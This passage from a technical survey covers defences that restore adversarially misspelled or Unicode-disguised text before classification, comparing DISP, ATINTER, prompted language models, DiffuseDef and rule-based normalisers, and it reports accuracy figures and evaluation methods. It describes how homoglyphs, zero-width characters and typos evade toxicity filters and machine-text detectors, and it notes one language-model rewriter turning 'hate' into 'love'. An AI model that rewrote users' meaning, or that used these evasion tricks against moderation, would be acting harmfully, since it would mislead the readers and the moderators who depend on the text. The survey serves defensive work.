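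DISP made these mistakes because it discards the letters of a flagged word. A reader can tell that "funtny" isn't "silly", but the second model received only a blank, and one of the neighbouring words was the misspelt "painfulily". In another review, "My reaction in a word: disapponitment", the context provides almost no clue to the last word, and DISP replaced it with "that". In terms of Bayes' rule, DISP uses P(w | context) but drops P(s | w), while BERT-Defense, a later design, uses both. Like the neutral-word fallback, though, discarding the letters helps by leaving an attacker fewer distinct inputs to try.

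Zhou and colleagues tested DISP on SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews. For each sentence they made 50 random alterations and kept one that changed BERT's label, or the most damaging one if none did. The table gives the percentage of sentences labelled correctly.

| Defence for BERT | No attack | Insertion | Deletion | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 65.0 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
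| Spelling corrector | 91.7 | 90.8 | 81.9 | 88.4 |
| DISP | 92.3 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 83.0 |
| Spelling corrector, then DISP | 92.0 | 91.3 | 86.8 | 90.6 |

DISP had no effect on clean accuracy, but an ordinary spelling corrector did much better than DISP against insertions and swaps. To find out where DISP lost accuracy, Zhou and colleagues replaced each flagged word with the true original. Accuracy against insertions rose to 87.7%. About half of the loss therefore comes from bad replacements and half from altered words the discriminator missed.

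However, on IMDb reviews, which average 262 words, DISP did better than the corrector, scoring 93.1% against insertions compared with 88.3%. The corrector changed many unusual but correct words, and fewer than one in twenty of its changes were to attacked words. This lowered clean accuracy from 94.3% to 91.9%, while DISP kept it at 93.8%. A word's letters are therefore too useful to discard in short texts, but in long texts it matters more to leave correct words unchanged.

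DISP also transfers between collections of similar text. A version trained on IMDb reviews came within a point of the original on SST-2 for all three kinds of misspelling. Both collections are about films, so transfer to other kinds of text remains untested.

### Learning to rewrite the whole text

Both designs so far work on one word at a time. ATINTER, which Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, reads the whole text and writes a new one. Its rewriter is T5, a language model that Google trained to turn one text into another. T5 can split a word, join two words or delete a phrase, which is difficult for a model that has to output one word per position.

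The training pairs come from attacks on a particular classifier. Gupta and colleagues ran TextFooler, a program that replaces words with near-synonyms, against BERT on every text in the training set. TextFooler makes one replacement at a time, and each lowers BERT's confidence in the correct label. If x is the original and x(1), x(2), …, x(k) are the successive versions, the rewriter T has to learn

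T(x(i)) = x for every i from 1 to k, and T(x) = x.

In the film review, TextFooler might first change "funny" to "comical" and then "bad" to "naughty". That would give three training pairs, with zero, one and two replacements in the input and the original sentence as the target each time. The pair with no replacements teaches the model to leave clean text alone. T5's usual training objective is the token-by-token cross-entropy of the correct text.

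None of these pairs contains a misspelling. To correct "gbad" and produce the desired output, "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", ATINTER has to rely on what T5 learned from ordinary text before this training.

The tests covered four datasets: SST-2, a second set of film reviews (MR), news topics (AG News), and sentence pairs where the classifier decides whether one follows from the other (MNLI). The table shows the percentage of originally correct labels that stayed correct under each attack, without and with ATINTER. This is 100% minus the attack success rate, so it is slightly higher than accuracy under attack.

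| Attack | What it changes | SST-2 | MR | AG News | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | characters | 18.6 → 25.3 | 22.3 → 32.5 | 38.9 → 49.7 | 4.2 → 9.5 |
| TextBugger | characters and words | 31.3 → 40.5 | 37.3 → 45.7 | 47.7 → 63.9 | 4.2 → 9.7 |
| TextFooler | words | 4.8 → 24.0 | 10.7 → 21.1 | 18.2 → 73.0 | 1.1 → 16.1 |
| PWWS | words | 13.4 → 22.9 | 18.7 → 26.4 | 43.2 → 63.9 | 2.4 → 10.9 |
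| BAE | words | 33.9 → 34.2 | 38.4 → 38.6 | 84.8 → 87.3 | 19.3 → 20.4 |

ATINTER never lowered clean accuracy by more than half a point. Its average gain is about 8 points against DeepWordBug, the only purely character-level attack tested, compared with 25 against TextFooler, the attack used in training. Some of what ATINTER learned from synonyms carries over to misspellings, but DeepWordBug still flipped three quarters of the correct labels on SST-2, so training on typos makes more sense when they are the main threat.

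Larger rewriters defend much better against DeepWordBug. With the smallest T5 (60 million parameters), 17.5% of correct SST-2 labels stayed correct under attack, slightly fewer than with no defence. The figure rose to 25.3% with the standard model (220 million), 39.5% with the next size up (770 million) and 54.8% with the largest (3 billion). All four had the same training pairs, so the gain probably arises because larger models model English better. Clean accuracy stayed at about 92% throughout.

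ATINTER needs a classifier to generate its training pairs, but once trained it can be used with a different one. The version trained on attacks against BERT raised the share of RoBERTa's labels that survived attack from 5.0% to 25.1%, about the same gain as for BERT. ATINTER transferred less well between tasks. On AG News, the version trained on film reviews reached 30.8%, compared with 73.0% for the version trained on news. Gupta and colleagues ran these transfer tests only with TextFooler, so the results don't show how well ATINTER's ability to correct misspellings transfers.

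Long texts are another weakness of ATINTER. *DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that its accuracy on IMDb reviews under TextBugger was 15.0%, compared with 8.3% for BERT without a defence. ATINTER also adds delay. Gupta and colleagues measured 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 for a classifier retrained to resist attacks.

### Asking a general language model to correct the text

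Some defences use models that weren't trained to denoise text. *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses machine translation, among other methods. The method runs each text through two different classifiers and flags it if their labels differ or their probabilities are too far apart. It then translates the flagged text into another language and back, repeatedly, until a statistical test favours one label. This repaired about 80% of attacked texts, taking one second per text at best, but it requires a second classifier for the same task.

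A general language model needs only an instruction to act as a denoiser. *ExplainableGuard* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "gaol" is corrected to "goal" in the question "What is your new year resolution, short term and long term gaol for 2017?" "Gaol" is itself a word, so correcting it takes context. A current model asked to correct the spelling in the film review would very probably return "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", since it can use the letters and the context together.

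Jiang, Shi and colleagues include a direct comparison with ATINTER in *Text Laundering*. They had ChatGPT paraphrase every input. They also collected its paraphrases of 10,000 sentences. They then trained GPT-2, a much smaller model that runs locally, to imitate those paraphrases, using a cross-entropy loss on each token ChatGPT had written. The table gives BERT's accuracy on clean text and on text attacked with DeepWordBug.

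| Rewriter in front of BERT | SST-2, clean | SST-2, attacked | AG News, clean | AG News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 | 16.7 | 94.2 | 37.4 |
| ATINTER | 92.0 | 35.6 | 93.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-2 | 88.0 | 67.1 | 89.4 | 75.7 |
| ChatGPT | 91.9 | 85.3 | 92.9 | 87.8 |

ChatGPT restored most of the accuracy lost to the attacks and lowered clean accuracy by about 1 point. GPT-2 provided much of the same benefit but lowered clean accuracy by more than 4 points. Jiang and colleagues used ready-made texts that already fooled BERT, so accuracy under attack is higher here than it would be against an attacker's best effort. Gupta and colleagues let the attack query the rewriter and classifier together, which probably explains most of the difference between ATINTER's 67.2% on news here and its 49.7% in the earlier table.

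Lin, Tanaka and Zhao (2024), in *Large Language Model Sentinel*, used a longer prompt. It describes the classification task, warns that some inputs may be attacks, and instructs the model to leave normal sentences unchanged. In other sentences, the model should change as few characters as possible, correct clear spelling errors and remove redundant symbols. The downstream classifier, GPT-3.5, labelled 97.7% of clean SST-2 sentences correctly. With the defence, its accuracy under three kinds of character attack was between 75.8% and 96.1%.

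Accuracy was surprisingly poor against an attack that only appends at most two stray characters to a sentence. It was 89.1%, or 66.4% when the attacking model had examples to work from. A simple rule could have removed those characters. Lin and colleagues' remedy was to add a description of the attack to the prompt, which requires the builder to know about the attack.

Telling the rewriter what the task is creates a deeper problem. Lin and colleagues' prompt instructs the language model to change attacked sentences so that they get the correct label. To do that, the model has to decide on the label itself and write it into the text, so the builder could ask it for the label directly and drop the downstream classifier.

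Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Text Purification*, went further and put the true label into the prompt. On AG News, a synonym attack cut BERT's accuracy to 19.4%, and GPT-3.5 with this prompt raised it to 81.3%. The true label isn't available in a real pipeline, so a better guide for builders is the 52.7% accuracy reached with a plain request for a paraphrase.

Rewriters that are free to change the meaning can also do harm. *ExplainableGuard* uses DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In a mostly favourable review that ended with "I hate the movie", the model changed "hate" to "love", on the grounds that "hate" didn't fit the rest of the review. Guan and colleagues count this as a success because the word came from an attacker. But people write mixed reviews, and the same edit would reverse the opinion of a reviewer who meant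 what they wrote.

The extra reasoning didn't add much protection either. On SST-2, it lowered the success rate of a mixed set of attacks from 56.0% to 40.9%, while Lin and colleagues' simpler prompt lowered it to 23.8%. Guan and colleagues consider their system too slow for real-time use at high volume. The language models in all these experiments are now well behind the best, so newer ones would probably correct more errors. But a better model won't necessarily edit less, so it is safest to tell the model to correct only the spelling, without mentioning the classification task.

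Using an outside service means sending it every user's text, which may be unacceptable for private messages. Jiang and colleagues also found that ChatGPT sometimes refused to process an input. This would be a particular problem for a toxicity filter, because the service is most likely to refuse the texts that most need restoring.

### Denoising inside the classifier

DiffuseDef works on a classifier's hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model such as BERT computes from the text before it chooses a label. Unlike the other designs, it doesn't restore the text. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes it as the most explicit use of diffusion to defend text classifiers. Diffusion models, best known for generating images, learn to remove random noise in small steps.

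Li, Zhou and colleagues first train the classifier, usually with a method that makes it more robust, and then freeze it. They take the hidden state h of a clean text and mix in random Gaussian noise ε:

h(t) = √a(t) · h + √(1 − a(t)) · ε

The number a(t) starts just below 1 and shrinks as t grows, so a larger t means more noise. A small added network D receives h(t) and t and has to predict the noise. The loss is the average of

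‖ε − D(h(t), t)‖²

over many texts, noise samples and values of t. This training involves no misspellings, so the builder doesn't need to know anything about the attack.

When a text comes in, DiffuseDef makes ten copies of its hidden state and adds a very small amount of noise to each. Then, in each of five steps, D predicts the noise and DiffuseDef subtracts a portion of it. The classifier gets the average of the ten results. The hope is that an attack's changes to the hidden state resemble noise closely enough for D to remove some of them.

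In a news item about a football club, an attack changed "Manchester United" to "Manchester Nations", which changed the classifier's label from Sports to World. Li, Zhou and colleagues translated the hidden states back into words after each denoising step. By the third step the label was Sports again, and after five steps "united" had reappeared. Several harmless words had turned into "the", so denoising also removes some real information. This loss seems to do little harm when the task is to identify the topic.

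On AG News, accuracy under TextBugger was 25.4% for ordinary BERT, 56.5% for BERT with robust training alone, and 86.0% with DiffuseDef added to robust training. Clean accuracy with DiffuseDef was 94.8%, compared with 94.4% for ordinary BERT. Leaving out the averaging reduced accuracy under attack to 65.8%, and leaving out the denoising reduced it to 58.4%, so the defence needs both. None of the tests used character edits alone.

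The denoiser increases the computation per text almost sixfold, from 46 to 267 billion operations. An attacker might also overcome part of the defence by repeating each query and averaging the answers. The added noise is random, so the classifier's confidence varies from one query to the next, which makes the most influential word harder to find without averaging.

### Comparing the designs

The accuracies in this section can't be ranked across papers, because the attacks ranged from 50 random alterations to a full search and few were designed around the defence. Some choices are still fairly clear. If the only threat is misspelling and the texts are short, a spelling corrector is the best starting point, and a more complex design is worth keeping only if it does better. If inputs are long or full of unusual words, it is worth having a separate step that decides which words to change. A general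 language model had the best results against misspellings in the one direct comparison of rewriters, so it is a good choice if the delay and loss of privacy are acceptable. DiffuseDef suits builders who control the classifier and have enough computing power for the extra work.

| Design | What the builder must know about the attack | Does it need the classifier? | How it can alter clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
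| Contextual denoising autoencoder | The kinds of corruption, but not the target words | Not to train the denoiser, but the classifier must learn to use its output | Can mistake a rare or innocent word for a disguised one |
| DISP | The kinds of alteration, to train the discriminator | No | Replaces wrongly flagged words with similar or unrelated ones |
| ATINTER | At least one attack program, to generate training pairs | Yes for training, but it can then serve other classifiers | Can rewrite any part of the text, though clean accuracy barely changed in tests |
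| Prompted language model | Nothing at first, though a description of the attack can help | No | Can change the style, drop words or reverse the meaning |
| DiffuseDef | Nothing | Yes, including its hidden states | Leaves the text as it is but can blur details in the hidden states |

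## Placing the denoiser between the raw input and the classifier

Most neural denoisers learn from misspellings made of ordinary letters. An attacker can also use characters absent from the denoiser's training data, such as a Cyrillic а in place of the Latin one, or an invisible zero-width space. The encoding in Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser cannot represent either character. Simple rules can undo most of these tricks, so it makes sense to apply them first and use the neural denoiser for the errors that rules can't fix.

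### The order of the steps

Suppose an attacker swaps two letters of "beautiful" to get "beuatiful", then replaces the a with a Cyrillic а and the f with the full-width ｆ used in East Asian typesetting, and inserts a zero-width space after the t. The table shows the word at each stage of the pipeline, with a dot marking the zero-width space.

| Step | Result | Why the step comes here |
|---|---|---|
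| Decode | beuаt·iｆul | The later rules work on characters, not bytes |
| Remove invisible characters | beuаtiｆul | They can split a word that looks whole |
| Map homoglyphs and other variants | beuatiful | The denoiser knows only ordinary letters |
| Apply the neural denoiser | beautiful | The remaining error needs knowledge of words and context |
| Tokenise | beautiful | Tokenising the misspelling would give the classifier fragments |
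| Classify | positive | The classifier receives only restored text |

Decoding turns stored bytes into characters, each of which has a number called a code point. The Latin a is U+0061 and the Cyrillic а is U+0430. Text from the web may also contain HTML codes such as "&#97;", which a browser displays as "a". The pipeline should decode whatever the reader's software will decode, since the attacker wants people to read the text normally.

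Removing invisible characters and mapping homoglyphs should both happen before the denoiser runs. The two steps can usually go in either order, because each rule acts on one character at a time.

### What Unicode normalisation does and doesn't change

Unicode, the standard that assigns the code points, often has several ways to write what a reader would call the same character. An é can be a single character, or an e followed by a separate accent. Normalisation rewrites equivalent strings so that they have identical codes. The NFKC form breaks each character into its simplest equivalents, puts any accents in a fixed order, and recombines letters with their accents.

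| Input | After NFKC |
|---|---|
| Full-width ｆ | f |
| The ligature ﬁ | fi |
| The old long s, ſ | s |
| 2⁹ | 29 |
| Cyrillic а | Cyrillic а |
| Zero-width space | Zero-width space |

NFKC converts the full-width ｆ to f because Unicode defines it as a variant of that letter. It does not change the Cyrillic а, which is a different letter that looks like the Latin a. It also leaves plain English text unchanged, including substitutions such as "0" for "o".

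In the fourth row, NFKC changes the meaning by turning 2⁹, which is 512, into 29. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text for this reason. The change matters less when only the classifier receives the normalised copy, but a classifier of scientific or mathematical text may need to distinguish 2⁹ from 29.

Homoglyphs need a separate table of look-alikes. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) describes one that maps, for example, the Cyrillic с to the Latin c. The table is meant for checking whether two strings look alike, which a program does by mapping both and comparing the results. The standard prohibits showing the mapped text to users or treating it as a normalised identifier.

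Applying the whole table to a classifier's input would damage ordinary English. The table maps both the capital I and the digit 1 to a lowercase l, and m to the pair rn, so "In 1 moment" would become "ln l rnornent". In *confusable detection without nfkc*, the developer paultendo describes a project that dropped the rule for m because it caused too many false alarms.

A builder therefore needs a shorter table, and should apply it after NFKC. The long s, for example, looks like f but means s, so the look-alike table turns "teſt" into "teft" while NFKC turns it into "test". In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, paultendo lists 31 such conflicts and finds that only 605 of the table's roughly 6,565 entries are still useful after NFKC has run. That count is for checking usernames, where paultendo recommends rejecting a suspicious name rather than rewriting it. A moderation system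 can't ask every writer to try again, so rewriting a private copy of the text is more reasonable there.

### Evidence from detectors of machine-written text

Two studies from 2026 measured the effect of these rules on detectors that label text as written by a person or by a machine. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) replaced characters in machine-written English with homoglyphs. With 5% of the characters replaced, 13% of the texts escaped a detector based on RoBERTa, and with 20% replaced, 41% did. Applying NFKC left the latter figure at 41%, while applying a table of common look-alikes cut it to 2%.

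This is strong evidence that NFKC alone isn't a defence against homoglyphs. The 2% figure is less certain to hold in other settings, because it comes from one detector and a table of common substitutions. An attacker who found a look-alike missing from the table would still evade the detector.

Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, asked whether to normalise text in training, at detection, or both. Their rules map homoglyphs to standard characters, simplify quotation marks and dashes, strip accents, remove invisible characters and collapse repeated spaces. They trained one detector on normalised text and another on raw text that included attacked examples, then tested each with and without normalising the input. The table gives the percentage of machine-written texts caught when the detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones.

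| Training text | Incoming text | Unattacked texts | All texts, including attacked ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 95.44 | 94.52 |
| Cleaned | Raw | 95.28 | 79.48 |
| Raw | Raw | 97.17 | 93.78 |
| Raw | Cleaned | 96.98 | 96.57 |

Training a detector on cleaned text and then deploying it without the cleaning is the combination to avoid. That detector caught 11.05% of texts with homoglyphs and 1.12% of those with zero-width spaces, because its training data contained no such characters. Training on raw text raised the figures to 85.78% and 73.80%. Adding cleaning at deployment brought both to 96.98%, the same as the detector's score on unattacked text.

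The best result came from training the detector on raw text and giving it cleaned input. This probably worked because the raw training set already contained plenty of ordinary text, so the cleaned input resembled text the detector was trained on. The usual advice to use the same preprocessing in training and deployment is still a good default, and both matched pairs in the table do well.

Cleaning the training set also shrank it, because many attacked examples became exact copies of their originals and the duplicates were removed. In a sample from the attack collection, this discarded 35.4% of the examples. The detector trained on cleaned text therefore had fewer examples to learn from, which may explain part of its lower score.

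The best combination's 2-point lead over fully matched cleaning isn't firm evidence that it works better. When Mady and colleagues trained one configuration three times from different random starting points, this measure varied by more than 10 points. The 15-point loss from dropping the cleaning is easier to trust, since it has a clear mechanism and is concentrated in the two attacks that the cleaning removes. A sensible rule is to deploy with at least the cleaning used in training. Extra cleaning at deployment may be safe, but the builder should test it.

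Cleaning did almost nothing outside those two attacks, so a denoiser is still needed for misspellings. On two collections without Unicode tricks, adding the cleaning step at deployment left the scores unchanged to four decimal places.

### A pipeline built from rules

Meta's Adversarial Text Normalizer shows how far rules can go without a neural denoiser. Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov (2022), in *Adversarial Text Normalization*, designed it to run before tokenisation and leave the classifier unchanged. It has three sets of rules:

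- For inserted characters, it splits the text at spaces and counts the punctuation marks inside each word. If there are too many and the word doesn't look like a web address, it replaces the marks with spaces and joins the single letters that remain. "S.t.u.p.i.d" becomes "Stupid".
- For replaced characters, it looks up fancy fonts and look-alikes in a table.
- For censored words, it searches for patterns based on a list of common toxic terms, so "k!ll" becomes "kill".

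Bitton and colleagues tested the normaliser on hate speech classifiers that had already been retrained on difficult examples. The table gives scores out of 100 for the classifier trained on all available rounds of examples.

| Attack | Without the normaliser | With it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.27 | 80.27 |
| Zero-width characters | 46.87 | 80.38 |
| Fancy fonts | 50.43 | 78.91 |
| Unicode look-alikes | 59.34 | 79.08 |
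| Inserted punctuation | 50.74 | 56.43 |
| Inserted spaces | 45.84 | 52.05 |
| Keyboard look-alikes, such as @ for a | 56.17 | 56.19 |
| Typos | 61.81 | 61.74 |

The rules almost completely undo the first three attacks, where each strange character has one obvious replacement or should be deleted. They recover much less when the attacker inserts punctuation or spaces, because the right word boundaries aren't always clear. They don't correct typos at all, so a neural denoiser is placed after them to fill this gap.

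Bitton and colleagues also asked security specialists to write 98 attacked examples. For the second half of the session, they had the normaliser's code and instructions to get around it. Averaged over five classifiers, the score was 39.52 without the normaliser and 41.32 with it. That gain of 1.8 points is very small, though Bitton and colleagues describe the gains against such attackers as sufficient. Many of the examples used typos or keyboard look-alikes, so the specialists didn't need to defeat the normaliser rules that worked.

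Bitton and colleagues recommend retraining for attacks that change the wording and normalisation for those that change the characters. A new normalisation rule is also faster to deploy than a new classifier, because an engineer can write a function to reverse a newly discovered trick without collecting examples or training anything.

### Adding spelling correction and translation

*TextShelter* (Chang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) puts a neural spelling corrector between a dictionary of look-alike characters (homoglyphs) and a translation step. It treats any character outside a basic list of Latin letters, digits and punctuation as suspicious and looks it up in the dictionary. Chang, Gao and colleagues built the dictionary by shrinking images of characters to 3 × 3 pixels and comparing them. Text with no suspicious characters skips the lookup.

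The spelling corrector is a semi-character network with ELMo, similar to the one that Jayanthi and colleagues tested, but it is trained on noise that also alters first and last letters. The last step translates the text into Chinese and back, in the hope that the translator will replace an attacker's odd synonyms with more common words. Translation comes last because misspellings can confuse the translator.

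The steps work better together. On SST-2, a mixture of character changes and synonyms cut an LSTM classifier's accuracy to 39.70%. Spelling correction alone raised it to 49.88%, and translation alone to 59.37%. Using both raised it to 73.35%, a larger gain than the two separate gains combined. Adding the homoglyph step raised it to 75.23%, while accuracy on clean text fell from 83.20% to 81.65%.

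A more direct test of order ran DISP both before and after the word recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues. On attacked IMDb reviews, one classifier reached 44.60% accuracy with the recogniser first and 26.80% with DISP first. Running the recogniser first gave higher accuracy for all four classifiers, by 11 to 18 percentage points. A plausible reason is that DISP guesses from context, and the recogniser repairs some of that context.

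A builder who faces only character-level attacks may not need the full TextShelter pipeline. Chang and colleagues compared it with the word recogniser alone in nine combinations of dataset and classifier. TextShelter did better in eight, but in six of those it led by less than 6 points. It has a much larger advantage against synonym attacks, but its rewriting step can alter any part of the text.

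### Retraining the classifier or leaving it unchanged

Both pipelines leave the classifier unchanged, which avoids the work of retraining it. This works well when the denoised text resembles the classifier's training text.

Some denoisers leave visible artefacts in their output, such as the lower-case text and stray "a"s that the word recogniser produces with the neutral fallback. A classifier trained on ordinary reviews may handle such sentences poorly. Denoising the training set and retraining the classifier on the result would expose it to these artefacts.

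The results from the machine-text detectors suggest keeping the raw examples in the training data too. A classifier that trains only on denoised text never learns to handle the errors a denoiser misses. Training on both versions should give some protection when the denoiser fails, although neither of the 2026 studies tested this with a neural denoiser.

A software update can create a mismatch even if the classifier hasn't changed. Unicode guarantees that NFKC results will stay the same for characters already in the standard, but Unicode's table of look-alike characters can change between versions. A builder should record the versions of the table and the denoiser alongside the classifier, and retest the whole pipeline before changing any of them.

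### Denoising everything or only flagged inputs

Running the denoiser only on suspicious inputs saves time and protects clean text from unnecessary changes. The rules for invisible characters and homoglyphs take little compute and can run on every input, so being selective mainly matters for the neural step.

Mixed alphabets are one possible flag. English words rarely contain both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can detect the mix from the code points alone. But a test for mixed alphabets misses "ѕсоре", an example from the Unicode Consortium that looks like "scope" but is entirely Cyrillic. It also misses "Circ1e", because digits belong to no single alphabet.

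The obvious way to flag misspellings is to look for words missing from a dictionary, but this misses errors that happen to be real words. A neural flagging model such as DISP's discriminator can use context, but it takes time to run and also makes mistakes.

The missed inputs limit what the denoiser can achieve. If the flag catches a share r of attacked inputs, then

accuracy under attack = r × (accuracy with the denoiser) + (1 − r) × (accuracy without it),

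assuming that missed inputs are no harder or easier than the others. Against one edit, BERT scored 75.0% with the neutral-word recogniser and 45.8% without it. A flag that caught 90% of attacks would give about 72%. This looks like a small loss, but an attacker who knows about the flag can search for edits that avoid it, and accuracy could then fall towards 45.8%. Selective denoising is therefore easier to justify for accidental errors than for deliberate attacks.

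### Names, code, dialect and other languages

Rules that are harmless in English can corrupt text in other languages. The Russian word "сор", meaning litter, becomes "cop" if the pipeline replaces each letter with its Latin look-alike. Persian and Sinhala need some invisible characters. In one Unicode Consortium example, a Persian word means "a letter" with an invisible separator and "names of" without it. A multilingual service should identify the language first and apply the English rules only to English passages. It can still replace a Cyrillic letter with its look-alike inside an otherwise Latin word.

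Names can be altered twice before they reach the classifier. Stripping accents turns "José" into "Jose", and the denoiser may then replace an unfamiliar name with a common word. A list of protected names helps, but an attacker may be able to disguise a misspelling as one of them.

Code and web addresses contain punctuation and abbreviations that look like errors. Meta's normaliser leaves web addresses unchanged, and a neural denoiser should leave both addresses and code unchanged. The exemption should cover only the address or code itself, since attackers could easily evade the defence if it skipped the whole message.

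Dialect is harder to protect with a rule. A denoiser trained on standard English may "correct" a deliberate spelling such as "gonna", which can remove information about tone or meaning. Mady and colleagues warn that detectors can wrongly flag minority dialects and the writing of non-native speakers. A denoiser could add to this problem, so its builder should test it separately on text from those groups.

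A denoiser can also wrongly change ordinary contractions. An early version of TextShelter's dictionary listed "'ve" as a separate word, and the corrector sometimes changed it to "live". Chang and colleagues fixed this by treating the whole contraction as one word.

### Keeping the raw text for review

The pipeline should store the raw text and pass a copy through the denoiser. A moderator who sees only the restored text can't tell whether the writer used an insult or the denoiser introduced it. The raw text also preserves evidence of an attack, such as a zero-width space in the middle of a banned word.

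Reviewers benefit from seeing the original and denoised text side by side, with changes marked, including those to invisible characters. If the writer appeals, the reviewer should judge the message as sent. Keeping the original messages also makes it possible to run them through a new denoiser and see which labels change.

### Delay and cost

The Adversarial Text Normalizer processes about 77 texts a second on one server processor, or 13 milliseconds each. Bitton and colleagues left out of it anything that required understanding words because they thought it would take too much computation. TextShelter takes up to 2 seconds for a normal text and up to 5 for a very long one.

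At those rates, the normaliser would take about 3.6 hours to process a million messages, while TextShelter could take up to 23 days if it processed them one at a time. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different hardware. A service can also run many copies in parallel. A two-second delay may be acceptable when checking a product review before publication, but users would notice it in a live chat. A chat service could run the rules and a small word recogniser on every message, and send only uncertain cases to a slower model.

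## Measuring the defence on clean and on corrupted text

The same denoiser can look excellent on one kind of text and harmful on another. The smallest useful test therefore runs the classifier with and without the denoiser on clean, randomly corrupted, and attacker-corrupted versions of the same texts, giving six accuracy scores.

The two accuracies on clean text show how much accuracy the classifier loses when the denoiser is added. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests defences for image models, calls this loss the clean cost and measures it in percentage points, as accuracy without the defence minus accuracy with it. The two accuracies on random errors show how well the denoiser handles ordinary typos, and the two on errors chosen by an attacker show whether it works as a defence. Pruthi and colleagues published four of the six accuracies for BERT on film reviews.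 For random errors, they reported only how many words the recogniser got wrong.

Random errors can be artificial or real. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* describes a study that collected real errors by asking people to retype questions without fixing their mistakes. Artificial errors did slightly more damage on average than real ones. Artificial errors are easier to produce and vary, but real ones better represent what ordinary users will send.

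Testers have to run the attack separately against each system. If they reuse texts that fooled the bare classifier, they test the denoiser only against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

The tester should also corrupt texts from every class. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine detectors of machine-written text, including one that scores a text by how predictable its words are. On clean text, this detector scored a machine-written text above a human-written one 75.2% of the time. Inserting invisible characters into the machine-written texts raised the figure to 99.6%. When Shill and Nandi inserted the characters into the human-written texts too, it fell to 57.6%, and a threshold meant to flag 1% of human writers flagged 98% of them. The characters had pushed every text's score towards "machine". A spam filter could fail in the same way, and a tester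 who corrupted only the spam would miss the failure.

### Robust accuracy as a minimum

Let B(x) be the set of all versions of a text x that the attacker may produce, including x itself, and let y be the correct label. Jones and colleagues define robust accuracy with a minimum over this set. For a defended pipeline, it is

robust accuracy = average over (x, y) of [ min over x′ in B(x) of 1{C(W(x′)) = y} ]

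The term 1{…} equals 1 if the pipeline's label is right and 0 if it's wrong, so the minimum is 1 only if the pipeline is right on every version. If a review has 3,509 versions and the pipeline gets 3,508 of them right, the review still counts as a failure.

An attack is a search that ends with one version, a(x). Accuracy under that attack is

average over (x, y) of 1{C(W(a(x))) = y}

Since a(x) is one of the versions in B(x), its score can't be lower than the minimum over B(x). Accuracy under any one attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. The two are equal only if the attack finds a damaging version wherever one exists.

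It's usually impossible to tell how loose the bound is, because nobody can try every version of a text. When Jones and colleagues tested the word recogniser on six tasks, their search tried at most one variant per letter of each word. Accuracy averaged 35.3%, and they think the true robust accuracy is probably far lower. Their own defence allows an exhaustive check, which gave an accuracy of 71.3%, compared with 73.4% from the search. That gap is small, but their defence leaves an attacker very few distinct inputs, so the gap may be much larger for a denoiser.

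Using several attacks tightens the bound if the tester combines their results text by text. Suppose a pipeline labels 100 reviews correctly, one attack flips reviews 1 to 30, and another flips reviews 21 to 50. Accuracy is 70% under either attack alone, but an attacker who can use both flips 50 reviews and lowers it to 50%. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend taking the minimum for each text across attacks instead of comparing each attack's average.

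The formula also assumes that the correct label stays the same throughout B(x), but changing a single letter can break that assumption. Nguyen and Chen (2023), in *FiRo*, give the contradictory pair "Tom testified against John" and "Tom refused to turn on his friend". If an edit turns the second "Tom" into "Tim", the sentences no longer contradict each other, and a classifier is right to change its answer. People should check a sample of the attacked texts before counting changed predictions as failures.

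### Random errors and chosen errors

Random errors can make a weak system look safe. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* describes a 2007 experiment in which topic classifiers lost less accuracy than expected, even with errors in up to 40% of the words. Most of the damaged words were not very informative about the topic, and many informative ones were left intact.

An attacker doesn't have to accept a random draw. Suppose that each of 100 possible edits to a text has a 2% chance of causing an error, independently of the others. A random edit then succeeds 2% of the time. An attacker who can try all 100 fails only if every one of them fails, so the chance of success is

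1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Even a very reliable pipeline becomes vulnerable when an attacker can try many edits. Pruthi and colleagues' rules allow over a thousand one-letter edits to the film review about "downbeat darkness". If each edit has a 0.1% chance of causing an error, the chance that at least one works is about 64%.

Random testing is also a poor way to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

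Real edits aren't independent, though, which is why a denoiser can help. If it turns the 100 edited texts into only 10 distinct inputs, the attacker has 10 chances, and the success rate in the example drops from 87% to 18%. If all 100 come out the same, the rate drops to 2%. A denoiser can therefore help even when its output is wrong, as long as it makes the same error each time.

### What word error rate leaves out

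Word error rate has serious gaps as a measure of defence, although it is the obvious way to score a denoiser trained to get words right. It gives "the" and "beautiful" equal weight, but only "beautiful" has much effect on a sentiment classifier. It also penalises all wrong outputs equally, even though replacing "lovely" with "a" loses some information, while replacing it with "lonely" may reverse the label.

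Shill and Nandi found a similar problem with characters when they compared Unicode's full table of look-alikes with a short table of 47 entries. The full table reversed 98.0% of the attacker's substitutions and the short one only 61.8%, yet the detectors recovered about equally well with either. The full table also rewrote 15% of clean documents, compared with 3% for the short one. It increased false accusations against human writers for four of the nine detectors, while the short table increased them for none.

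The word recogniser protects BERT better when it falls back on a neutral word than on the background model, even though it gets more words wrong with the neutral word. To explain this, Pruthi and colleagues counted how many different inputs an attacker could get through to the classifier.

### Sensitivity

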